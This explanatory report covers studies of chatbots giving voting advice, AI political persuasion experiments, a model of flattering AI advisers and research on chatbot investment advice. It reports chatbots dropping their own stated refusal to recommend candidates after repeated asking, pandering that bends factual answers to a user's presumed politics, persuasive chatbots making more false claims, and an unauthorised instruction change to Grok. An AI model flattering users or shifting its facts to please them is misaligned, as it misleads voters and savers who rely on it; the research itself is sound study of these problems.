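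Researchers at Yale measured how often this happens when people talk to chatbots in their own way. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports that about 2,500 adults who already used chatbots at least weekly took part in October, across 35 states with Senate races. Of these, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. When people asked for a choice without giving their views, only Grok recommended anyone with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. When they had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. Gemini fell between the two, so its firm refusal in NPR's test was not typical of how it responds to voters.

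An audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) found almost the opposite for ChatGPT. The researchers recruited users in five states with close Senate races and, with their consent, sent questions through their accounts. Before the election, ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. About a week after the election, when the researchers asked whom the users should have voted for, ChatGPT named one in 34 of 616 answers. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) calls these results preliminary.

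| Test | Chatbot | What the user had told it | How often it named a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, before the vote | ChatGPT | One priority | 0.3% of answers |
| Princeton, 11–14 November | ChatGPT | One priority | 5.5% of answers |
| Yale, October | Grok | No views | 14% of conversations |
| Yale, October | Claude | Own views | 40% of conversations |
| Yale, October | ChatGPT | Own views | 79% of conversations |

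Part of the gap arises because a long conversation gives a chatbot many more chances to name a candidate than a single answer does. The questions also differed. Princeton's users stated a priority, such as the cost of childcare, but not what they wanted done about it, so they supplied a weight for the congruence formula but no position. Both candidates presumably wanted childcare to cost less, so a chatbot could pick one only by judging which policy works better. In the 34 answers where ChatGPT did pick, it mostly chose Democrats. Refusing was the better reply to such questions, whereas many of Yale's users had given the chatbot something it could match to a candidate.

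The Princeton audit also suggests that some safeguards depended on the election calendar. Before the vote, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, and afterwards none did. The researchers put their post-election questions in the past tense, which may also have changed the answers, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the date. Democracy Works gathers registration rules, deadlines and polling places, which help people vote but don't help them choose between two Senate candidates.

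Neither study shows that chatbots changed anyone's vote, but chatbot use may have grown late in the campaign. A survey by the National Conference on Citizenship found that 25% of Americans had used chatbots to learn about candidates, up from 14% two weeks earlier, according to Lebanon 24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*. The 25% figure is three times Pew's October figure for election information of any kind, and such a large jump within two weeks is reason for some caution.

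### What the companies had promised

None of the three large developers that published election policies clearly promised that its chatbot wouldn't recommend candidates. Anthropic wants answers that help people reach their own conclusions and don't steer them towards a viewpoint. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says ChatGPT should not manipulate users or hide facts to nudge them in a particular direction. Google's *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world* describes neutral tools that offer a range of perspectives when someone asks for an opinion, and Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, promises official data on polling places and deadlines but doesn't mention recommendations.

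Giving a list of left-wing candidates to a voter who asked for one doesn't obviously break any of these rules, since the voter chose the political leaning. The list fits least well with Google's rule about offering a range of perspectives, and Google's chatbot was the one that withheld it from NPR. The contradiction is plainer within the conversations, where a chatbot states a rule and stops following it two messages later.

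The companies' bias tests would not catch this behaviour either. Anthropic checks whether Claude gives opposing political views equally thorough treatment, and the models it tested in April scored 95% and 96%. A chatbot could get full marks while giving every liberal a list of Democrats and every conservative an equally careful list of Republicans. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both count a refusal to discuss certain political topics against a model. Developers therefore have a reason to make their models answer more, but conservatives are accusing them of bias and a blunt endorsement would be embarrassing. Together, these two pressures may explain why refusals give way, although no company has said so.

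Google has changed its approach the most. In 2024 it generally kept Gemini from answering questions about elections, but Gemini now answers them, according to Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), who compared six companies in *AI Election Policy*. They found no election policy for Meta AI, Grok or Copilot. Yet in NPR's test, Grok and Meta AI began with the same refusal as the others and gave way just as Claude and ChatGPT did, so a published policy made little visible difference.

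A legal ban may not stop chatbots from recommending candidates either. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises a study by the campaign group Ekō, which found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI had all recommended candidates before Brazil's elections. The entry describes this as a breach of electoral law.

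### Should a chatbot recommend anyone?

Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that AI shouldn't suggest how people vote. He wants chatbots to explain candidates' positions accurately and evenly and to show their sources, which he says people should check. Hall does want AI to suggest how citizens might vote and to judge candidates' claims, though he thinks today's chatbots are poor advisers.

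Ahmed's position is strong because a wrong fact is easier to catch than a skewed weighting. If a chatbot misreports a candidate's vote on a housing bill, the candidate, a journalist or a suspicious reader can check the record and prove it wrong, but nobody outside the company is likely to notice if it gives housing slightly too much weight in a few million private conversations. Gemini often failed to identify the closest party even when it had German voters' positions and priorities as numbers, and American voters who ask it for advice give it far less information. An answer that only describes the candidates can also mislead through what it omits, but it leaves voters to weigh the candidates themselves, and different voters will weigh them differently.

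The argument for recommending candidates is that even a mediocre recommendation, if based on a voter's own values, could improve on what people do without advice. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that most voters won't spend hours in the county clerk's office. They can rely on the party label in a race for governor, but not in a primary or a non-partisan contest for a water board, so they skip the race or pick a name. That pick can be arbitrary. In *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (1998), Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied 118 races in Ohio, which rotates the order of names between precincts. The order affected the result in about half of them, nearly always helping the candidate listed first. The effect was stronger in races with little publicity and no party labels.

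Researching a ballot also takes time. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore Democrat, told the newspaper that he had spent about 20 hours researching his previous ballot and one hour on this one, using Claude's summaries and checking some of its links. Robert Siebelink faced 61 candidates for governor of California and finished his whole ballot in under half an hour. He would have had far more to read if a chatbot had only explained all 61 candidates evenly. Neither man knows whether he chose better than he would have alone.

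Better evidence comes from an experiment in the 2024 election. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a non-partisan election encyclopaedia. The researchers tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used it reported choices that matched their policy preferences more closely than the comparison group's did, and they reported a stronger intention to vote. The experiment measured survey answers rather than ballots, and a purpose-built guide with a vetted source should do better than a general chatbot that searches the open web. Still, the result suggests that voters lose something when this kind of help is withheld. But Erikson warns that chatbots' advice will be weakest in local races, where there is little press coverage and candidates publish few details of their platforms.

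The dispute hardly matters in the most obscure races, because a chatbot with no information can neither explain nor recommend. Marketplace reports that when people asked about a seat on the board of Denver's regional transit district, chatbots gave uncertain answers about what it was or replied that it was not a real office. One candidate got Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the race would show up at all. Users can sometimes supply the missing information themselves. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board candidates' forum to a chatbot and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics more closely than he did agreed with his choices.

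Voters therefore lose the most from a refusal in the races between these extremes, such as a judgeship or a county commission, where the facts exist but nobody has collected them. When a chatbot refuses once and then answers a second request, the loss falls on people who take the first answer as final. Taylor got her advice because she knew how to ask again. The better rule is for chatbots to match candidates to voters who have said what they want, showing the criteria and sources, and to decline when voters have named only a topic or when the chatbot knows too little about the race.

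## Persuasion and flattery in political advice

A chatbot that has accurate information on every candidate's record may still give slanted advice. The company that runs it may want one side to win, or the chatbot may tell users what they would like to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Researchers have tested how much a determined owner could achieve by instructing chatbots to change people's minds and measuring how far opinions moved. Research on sycophancy has mostly examined the chatbots' answers, and only recently what people decide after reading them.

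### Chatbots with a candidate to promote

Hause Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election, then randomly assigned each one a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the experiment, which Nature published in December 2025. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot. The researchers had told it to stay polite and factual and to fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. According to Gizmodo, they also told it to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and opponents less likely.

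Conversations with a chatbot that favoured one candidate raised support for that candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The candidate's opponents moved more than supporters did. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later.

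Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where voters who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about ten points. In Massachusetts, the effect on opinions about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also reached double figures. The effects probably differed because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier, whereas few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics. If so, a slanted adviser has the most influence in obscure contests, where voters also have the most to gain from advice.

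Factual information was one of the best predictors of success among the 27 rhetorical strategies the researchers looked for. Most of the facts were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that promoted right-wing candidates made more false claims than those that promoted left-wing ones, although all had the same instruction to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge.

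### More claims, less accuracy

A much larger set of experiments, published in *Science* the same month, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for a fixed position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after. The researchers measured the effect by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

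A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect on their opinions remained.

Giving a chatbot information about the user so that it could tailor its arguments, a practice many people worry about, added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. Model size mattered more, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more than size, as two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The most effective of eight instructions told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

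The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would shift a participant's opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a campaign could build a persuasive chatbot without any AI company's permission.

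The same changes tended to make chatbots less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 466,769 claims using an AI fact-checker, which they validated against professional human fact-checkers, and it judged 81% of the claims accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

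Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since the model that researchers told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more plausible explanation for the false claims is that a chatbot told to produce two dozen facts in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones. Its owner could then spread a lot of false information without intending to lie.

### Against debaters and canvassers

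Two years earlier it was unclear whether AI could persuade better than people. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues reviewed trials from that period. Messages from GPT-4 were more persuasive than those of political consultants and other experts in one trial, but in another, messages from Claude 3 Opus were no more persuasive than those of ordinary people.

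Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tried to give humans the best possible chance against AI. They ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or to a model such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders included the 87 best performers from a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had weeks to prepare. The top performers in each group won up to £1,000.

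| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They added more facts, but their results improved too little to rule out chance.

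AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of false claims they heard.

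In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The average gift was 21 pence higher after a conversation with AI than after a neutral chat. It was 7 pence higher after a conversation with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. However, the canvassers had to work by text, without the advantages of being seen and heard in person.

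Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers questioned 2,782 people again. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The earlier conversations also had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### From paid experiments to elections

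The participants earned about £12 an hour to discuss politics for a median of 14 minutes, and nobody argued the other side. Outside the experiments, voters can close the window when a chatbot argues about housing policy, and they see rival advertisements and talk to friends who disagree. The experiments also measured agreement with a policy or warmth towards a candidate rather than votes, and someone can move three points towards Harris on a 100-point scale and still vote for Trump.

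Other differences could make a slanted adviser more effective than the experiments suggest. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, whereas a voter who asks a chatbot for help expects it to be impartial. Voters also often ask shortly before voting, so the advice's effect has less time to fade. Weekly conversations could renew an effect that would soon fade after a single one, though nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

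The number of people who ask limits the total effect. Suppose a million people vote, 3% of them ask the same slanted chatbot whom to support, and it persuades one in twenty of those. If all 1,500 switch from one of two candidates to the other, the margin changes by 3,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. Most elections have wider margins, although the BSW's near miss in Germany was far closer.

Chatbots that haven't been instructed to persuade look much less worrying. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that ordinary use of chatbots taught British participants about as much as searching the web did, and it reports no sign that the shift to chatbots will necessarily spread political misinformation. The results above show what a chatbot can do when it is told to take a side, but they don't show that the chatbots people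 use today take one.

### Who chooses the side

An owner can slant a chatbot's advice by training the model on chosen answers or, within minutes, by changing the instructions it receives before every conversation. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. Its maker, xAI, said someone had changed the instructions without authorisation, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Users noticed within hours because the result was so clumsy. They would have been much less likely to notice if the change had only affected which of two candidates' failures Grok mentioned first.

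Owners also face pressure from governments and customers. According to The New Republic, when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the company claimed that leading models leaned left and advertised its own model's lean as "comparable to Grok". Three months later President Trump signed an order that bars federal agencies from buying AI models that fail his administration's test of ideological neutrality. Meta and the government both said they were removing bias. But a company uses the same tools to remove a slant as to add one, and outsiders can't tell which it has done unless they agree on what a neutral answer would be.

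Advertising could have a similar effect. Erikson notes in Tech Policy Press that OpenAI is testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and that chatbots could one day suggest sponsored political content in their answers.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both parties in an election can use the same persuasive model, its maker can still decide which positions it will argue for. A company might, for example, let users generate arguments for a rent freeze but not against one.

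*Polarization by Design* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats public opinion as something elites can invest in. Because opinions are hard to change once formed, an elite that shifts them today will find it easier to pass its preferred policy later. A single conversation would probably be a poor investment, since its effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a company whose chatbot people consult all year could keep renewing the effect at almost no extra cost.

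### A model of a flattering adviser

An adviser can mislead people even if its owner has no political aims. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Summerfield and colleagues explain that raters tend to reward replies that echo their own views. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports a study in which chatbots were 49% more likely than humans to affirm the views of someone asking for advice.

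An AI adviser should give different recommendations to voters who care about different things, but it should give them the same answer about whether a rent cap reduces homelessness. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, the economists Egorov and Sonin (2026) study what happens when the factual answer also varies with the user. The AI in their model has more information than the user about a fact that affects the user's welfare, such as whether a policy works. It aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off. A user who hopes the policy works will feel better on hearing that it does, so the AI has a reason to tilt its answer that way.

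Suppose a policy is equally likely to work or fail. An honest but imperfect adviser says "it works" in 80% of the cases where it does and in 20% of the cases where it doesn't. Because the two cases were equally likely, a user who hears "it works" should now think the policy has an 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%, chance of working.

Now suppose the adviser flatters a user who wants the policy to work by changing half of its "it fails" answers to "it works". When the policy works, an honest adviser would say "it fails" 20% of the time, so changing half of those answers raises the share of "it works" answers from 80% to 90%. When the policy fails, the share rises from 20% to 60%.

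| Adviser | Says "it works" when it does | Says "it works" when it doesn't | Alert user's belief after "it works" | Naive user's belief after "it works" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Flattering | 90% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

After good news, a user who knows about the flattery calculates 90 / (90 + 60) and puts the probability that the policy works at 60%. A naive user takes the news at face value and still puts it at 80%. Both can take bad news as seriously as if it came from the honest adviser. The flattering adviser says "it fails" in 10% of the cases where the policy works and 40% of those where it doesn't, so the probability that the policy works still drops to 20%.

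An alert user avoids a biased belief but can't recover the lost information. Someone who acts on the adviser's answer is right 80% of the time with the honest adviser and 65% with the flattering one. In Egorov and Sonin's model, alert users also filter out the predictable political slant but still learn less, because the messages depend less on the facts.

The naive user also ends up with a biased belief. Averaged over good and bad news, this user puts the chance that the policy works at 65%, although it works only half the time. A naive opponent, who hopes the policy fails, is flattered in the opposite direction and averages 35%. The two began with the same belief and asked the same adviser about the same policy, yet they finish 30 points apart. Flattery has led two people who at first differed only in what they wanted to disagree about the facts as well.

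Egorov and Sonin add that more alert users can sometimes make the advice worse. For example, an adviser that expects users to discount its good news might exaggerate it further. The two also find that better-informed users receive more informative and less slanted advice. Someone who has read the research on rent caps won't change their mind much because of what a chatbot says, so an adviser gains little by flattering them. The voters who stood to gain most from good advice in the German study may therefore also attract the most flattery.

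### When wishes and beliefs diverge

In Egorov and Sonin's model, flattery from a chatbot does the most damage when people's hopes conflict with their beliefs. It does the least damage in the echo chamber that people usually fear, where the chatbot tells people who want a policy and already believe in it that they are right. These people are nearly certain already, so a welcome answer changes little.

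The example below uses the same invented numbers to show why. Three naive users all hope that the policy works, and each is told "it works" by an adviser that reports half its bad news as good. They differ in how likely they thought the policy was to work before they asked.

| Belief before | Naive user's belief after | What an alert user would believe | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 4 |
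| 50% | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 20% | 50% | 27% | 23 |

The bottom row of the table represents a voter who favours a rent cap on principle but suspects that it would make flats scarcer. That doubt may keep her from voting for it. The flattering answer raises her belief to 50%, although the advice justifies only 27%. The table assumes a fixed amount of flattery, but the kind of adviser Egorov and Sonin describe would flatter some users more than others.

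### Flattery in tests

Chatbots adapt factual answers to a user's politics. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with five political characters, ranging from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played each character in three tones and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots. It repeated the conversations 100 times. The characters never stated their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it.

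*AI Pandering*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, found that the chatbots converged on the character's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effects were strongest with the most extreme characters. The chatbots were doing more than respecting people's values, because a fact about vaccine safety is equally certain whatever the politics of the person asking.

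The test probably exaggerates how often this happens. The researchers told DeepSeek to debate the chatbot and try to convert it until DeepSeek succeeded or gave up. Most people who ask about immigration don't argue that persistently. Each character's beliefs also matched its wishes, and Egorov and Sonin expect flattery to matter least in that case. No human took part, so the study can't show whether anyone would have believed the answers.

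Studies of people give mixed evidence on that point. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) discusses the research on personal advice that Scientific American covered. Participants rated flattering answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones and said they were more likely to return after receiving them. They also rated both kinds of answer as equally neutral, so, like Egorov and Sonin's naive users, they could hardly have discounted the flattery.

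*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people's choices moved closer together on average after they consulted a chatbot that favoured their initial inclination, the opposite of what the naive model predicts. Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning before they consulted the chatbot. Of 30 tasks, ten showed a significant move towards the middle and only one a significant move apart. At the threshold the researchers used, chance alone would produce about three significant results in either direction, so the ten are unlikely to be due to chance, though the one may well be. The tasks were not specifically political, and people may hold on to a party's policy more firmly than to a plan for a new job.

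A flattering adviser can still bring people closer together if it flatters them only mildly. In the invented example, a supporter might start out 80% sure about policies that in fact work half the time. Honest advice would lower the supporter's average belief to 72%. If the adviser reported a quarter of its bad news as good, the average would be 78%, still a small move towards the middle. If it did this with half of its bad news, the average would rise to 83%. The experiment may therefore show that chatbots flatter people too little to cancel the value of their information, at least on everyday decisions.

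Warning people about flattery may not be enough to protect them. The alert user in the example knew exactly how often the adviser changed its answers. A user who thought it did so a quarter of the time, when it actually did so half the time, would put the probability that the good news was true at 68% instead of 60%. PPC Land describes a simulation by MIT researchers in which users knew that a chatbot might flatter them, but not how much, and could still end up convinced of something false. The chatbot didn't have to lie, because it could choose true statements that supported the user's belief, so fact-checking each statement would not reveal the problem.

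Another proposal is to slow the conversation down by having the chatbot begin with a fairly generic answer and let the discussion shape it from there. Fortune (2025) attributes this to Cen, one of the researchers on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about an election, which found that users can steer chatbots and that the models' responsiveness may make them less neutral. This approach would help voters who haven't yet worked out what they want. But a longer discussion also gives a chatbot more clues to the user's politics, and Bisbee and colleagues found that pandering began early in a conversation and sometimes escalated.

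### Measuring flattery without knowing the truth

Egorov and Sonin show how to measure how strongly an AI adviser responds to the facts about a real policy, even though testers can't change those facts to see whether its answer changes. Testers instead vary what they tell the AI about the user's wishes and beliefs, changing each separately, and work out its response to the facts from the pattern of answers.

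A simplified formula, which is an illustration and not their model, shows how this could work:

Advice = r × truth + (1 − r) × user's belief + t × user's wish

Advice, truth and belief are each a probability that the policy works. The wish is 1 if the user hopes the policy works and 0 if the user hopes it fails. The testers want to know r, the weight on the truth, and t, the amount of flattery.

Suppose they keep the user's wish the same and raise the user's stated belief from 20% to 60%. The chatbot's estimate rises by 16 points, which is 40% of the change in belief, so 1 − r is 0.4 and r is 0.6. They then keep the belief the same and switch the wish from failure to success. The estimate rises by 10 points, which gives t. They can do all this without knowing whether the policy works. If they had only compared a typical supporter, who hopes for success and thinks it 60% likely, with a typical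 opponent, who hopes for failure and thinks success 20% likely, they would have found a gap of 26 points but couldn't have told how much came from belief and how much from the wish.

The difference between a user's beliefs and hopes matters because a belief can be evidence. A nurse who doubts that a hospital reform will work may have seen something that the chatbot hasn't, so an honest chatbot could reasonably move a little towards her view. Her hope that the reform fails isn't evidence about whether it will work, so a chatbot that changes its view in response to that hope is flattering her.

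*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) comes fairly close to such an audit, since it considers a user's identity and opinion as separate influences on models' answers about subjects such as welfare. But identity is not quite the same as what a user wishes for, because a chatbot that learns a user is a Republican may infer beliefs as well as hopes, which would mix the two again. A cleaner test would have the same person say, for example, "I hope this works, but I doubt it" and then "I hope this fails, but I expect it to work".

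The illustrative formula also assumes that any weight the chatbot doesn't give to the user's belief goes to the truth, but it might go to an answer the chatbot's owner prefers. If a company made its chatbot rate one party's policies ten points too favourably for every user, comparing the answers given to supporters and opponents would not reveal the slant. Testers could put the same questions to each new version of the chatbot and look for sudden changes. That might catch an owner who added the slant before an election, but not one who built it in from the start.

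## Savers who ask a chatbot where to invest

Advice about savings is easier to judge than advice about candidates, because economists broadly agree on what most people should do: pay off expensive debts, keep some cash for emergencies, put long-term savings into cheap funds that hold many companies' shares, and hold fewer shares as they get older. Researchers can compare a chatbot's advice with these rules, with what savers already do and with what human advisers recommend.

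### What savers leave out

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write to a chatbot as if they wanted its help. Each person wrote one message describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The messages were short. An earlier draft of the paper reported that the descriptions averaged 43 words and that only 34% of them included a dollar amount.

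One 23-year-old wrote that they earned $30,000 a year, spent little beyond food and gas, and wanted slow gains from a fairly safe investment. They didn't mention debts, rent, existing savings or an employer's pension plan. The researchers changed the age and income slightly and sent the message to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which dealt with the gaps by giving conditional advice. It recommended building an emergency fund and paying off high-interest debt before investing. If the employer matched pension contributions, it advised contributing enough to get the full match. Other savings could go into a fund that tracks the whole stock market, or into one that moves from shares to bonds as retirement approaches.

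This is sound advice, but the saver has to work out which conditions apply. Suppose they have $3,000 to spare and owe $3,000 on a credit card at 20% interest. Paying off the card saves $600 in interest over a year, while a fund that returns 5% earns $150. A saver who skips the conditions and buys the fund ends up $450 worse off. The reply also suggested a retirement account that saves tax later instead of now. That suits someone who expects to earn more in future, but the saver hadn't said they did.

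Clients of a robo-adviser must state in a questionnaire when they will need the money, whereas a chatbot will give advice without that information. Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023), in *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, found that GPT-4's portfolios hardly changed with how long the client planned to invest. Someone who needs a house deposit in two years can't wait for share prices to recover from a fall. GPT-5.2 does recommend fewer shares to people over 45, but it's hard to tell from someone's age when they want to buy a house.

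Chatbots are better at supplying general knowledge savers lack. Emergency cash or something similar came up in 83% of GPT-5.2's replies, although only 6% of the savers had mentioned it.

### Compared with no advice

To see where such advice would lead, Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people's finances from age 22 to 89. For each year, they picked a message from a respondent of similar age, income and employment, replaced the figures with the simulated person's own, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and put into four kinds of investment. The simulation then drew that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, using patterns from American data.

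The advice clearly improved on what the respondents were doing. A third of them held no shares, and at every age more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Almost all the simulated savers held shares, mostly through diversified funds, and almost all had more than $10,000 by age 30. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

Saving more is not always better, however. According to the earlier draft, the advice would be ideal only for someone who valued next year's spending about 4% more than this year's, whereas economists usually assume that people would rather spend sooner. The high saving rate may partly come from how the second model converted the replies into yearly amounts. The reply to a 22-year-old on $29,480 suggested saving 15–30% of income but added that even $50 to $200 a month would be fine. The second model recorded $6,633 a year, the middle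 of the percentage range. The smaller amounts come to $600 to $2,400 a year, which seems more realistic on that income, so the simulation may overstate how much wealth the advice would create.

The advice also handled shocks badly. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and those following GPT-5.2's advice cut their spending by about half too, even when they had plenty of savings to draw on. The advice let portfolios drift as well. If a saver has 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and shares then rise by half, shares make up 69% of the portfolio. A saver who wants to keep the original level of risk should sell some shares, but GPT-5.2 mostly advised on where to put new money and left existing investments alone.

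The cuts after a job loss were smaller when the researchers wrote the messages themselves, with complete financial details and a request for professional advice, but the portfolios still drifted. "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is," Choukhmane told MIT Sloan, his business school.

Differences between prompts also affect wealth. Women and people with less financial knowledge wrote messages that led the model to recommend fewer shares, and people who had never used AI for financial guidance wrote messages that led it to recommend saving less. By age 60, the simulated groups differed in wealth by roughly 4–6%. To find out how much of the gender gap came from the model, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added a label such as "I am a man". Two-thirds of the difference in recommended share funds came from what men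 and women wrote, and one-third came from the label alone. Women live longer on average, so their savings have to last longer, which gives the model little reason to recommend fewer shares to them. Labels for race made almost no difference.

All these gains assume that people would follow the advice, which the study did not test. The closest evidence from real accounts comes from robo-advisers. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) cites research in which robo-advisers gave investors better-diversified portfolios and higher returns for the risk they took, but also made their portfolios more alike. However, a robo-adviser also buys the funds, while someone using an ordinary chatbot still has to open an account and place the order.

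### Compared with an index fund

In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and colleagues (2025) judged chatbots' portfolios against a stricter standard, a fund that tracks share prices worldwide. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for people aged 15, 30 or 50 who wanted to take low, medium or high risks. They made each request ten times, which gave 270 portfolios.

| Share of the money invested in | Chatbots | World index fund |
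|---|---|---|
| American shares | Over 93% | 59% |
| The three most heavily traded investments | Up to 28% | 9% |
| Investments the study counted as actively managed | Over 51% | 0% |

The comparison is too harsh on the chatbots in places. Winder and colleagues counted bonds and money-market investments as actively managed, although a cautious saver may well need them. Copilot put over 46% of cautious investors' money into government bond funds, which the study recorded as a risky concentration in one sector. The world fund holds only shares, so it would be a poor choice for a 50-year-old who wants little risk.

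The concentration in American shares is harder to excuse. The prompt named no country, and its dollar amount reasonably suggested an American saver, but American savers also benefit from owning foreign companies. The concentration did no visible harm over the next 18 months. ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios had about the same Sharpe ratio (the return above a safe interest rate, divided by how much the value fluctuates) as the world fund, though Copilot's was significantly worse. But technology shares rose strongly in that period, so the test couldn't measure what such portfolios would lose in a technology crash.

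Winder and colleagues found similar risks with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. GPT-5.2 recommended broader funds, which may reflect differences in the prompts as well as a better model. Winder and colleagues asked for a table of named investments with ticker symbols, which invites a list of individual companies, while Choukhmane's savers mostly asked in general terms. When the researchers told ChatGPT that they didn't want to pay management fees, it still put over 48% of the money into active funds and single shares.

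Other studies have reached more favourable conclusions about chatbots. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, had 32 models recommend portfolios for 64 types of investor and judged the advice generally suitable. Their earlier GPT-4 study found that, for the risk taken, the model's portfolios would have performed as well in the past as a professionally managed one. That is weak evidence, because the model's training data may have included news about which investments did well. Schneider and Yilmaz, in *Stock portfolio selection based on risk appetite*, found that GPT-4o beat the market benchmark in the United States, while the older GPT-4 had the highest returns in Europe. If skill explained the results, the same model would more likely have come first in both places.

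### Compared with private bankers

Baeckström and Matkovskyy compared ChatGPT and Gemini with 190 professional advisers at private banks in western Europe. The advisers and the models read the same ten descriptions of fictional clients and chose one of seven portfolios for each, from the safest (1) to the riskiest (7). The advisers' choices averaged 3.68. ChatGPT's averaged 0.19 lower and Gemini's 1.15 lower.

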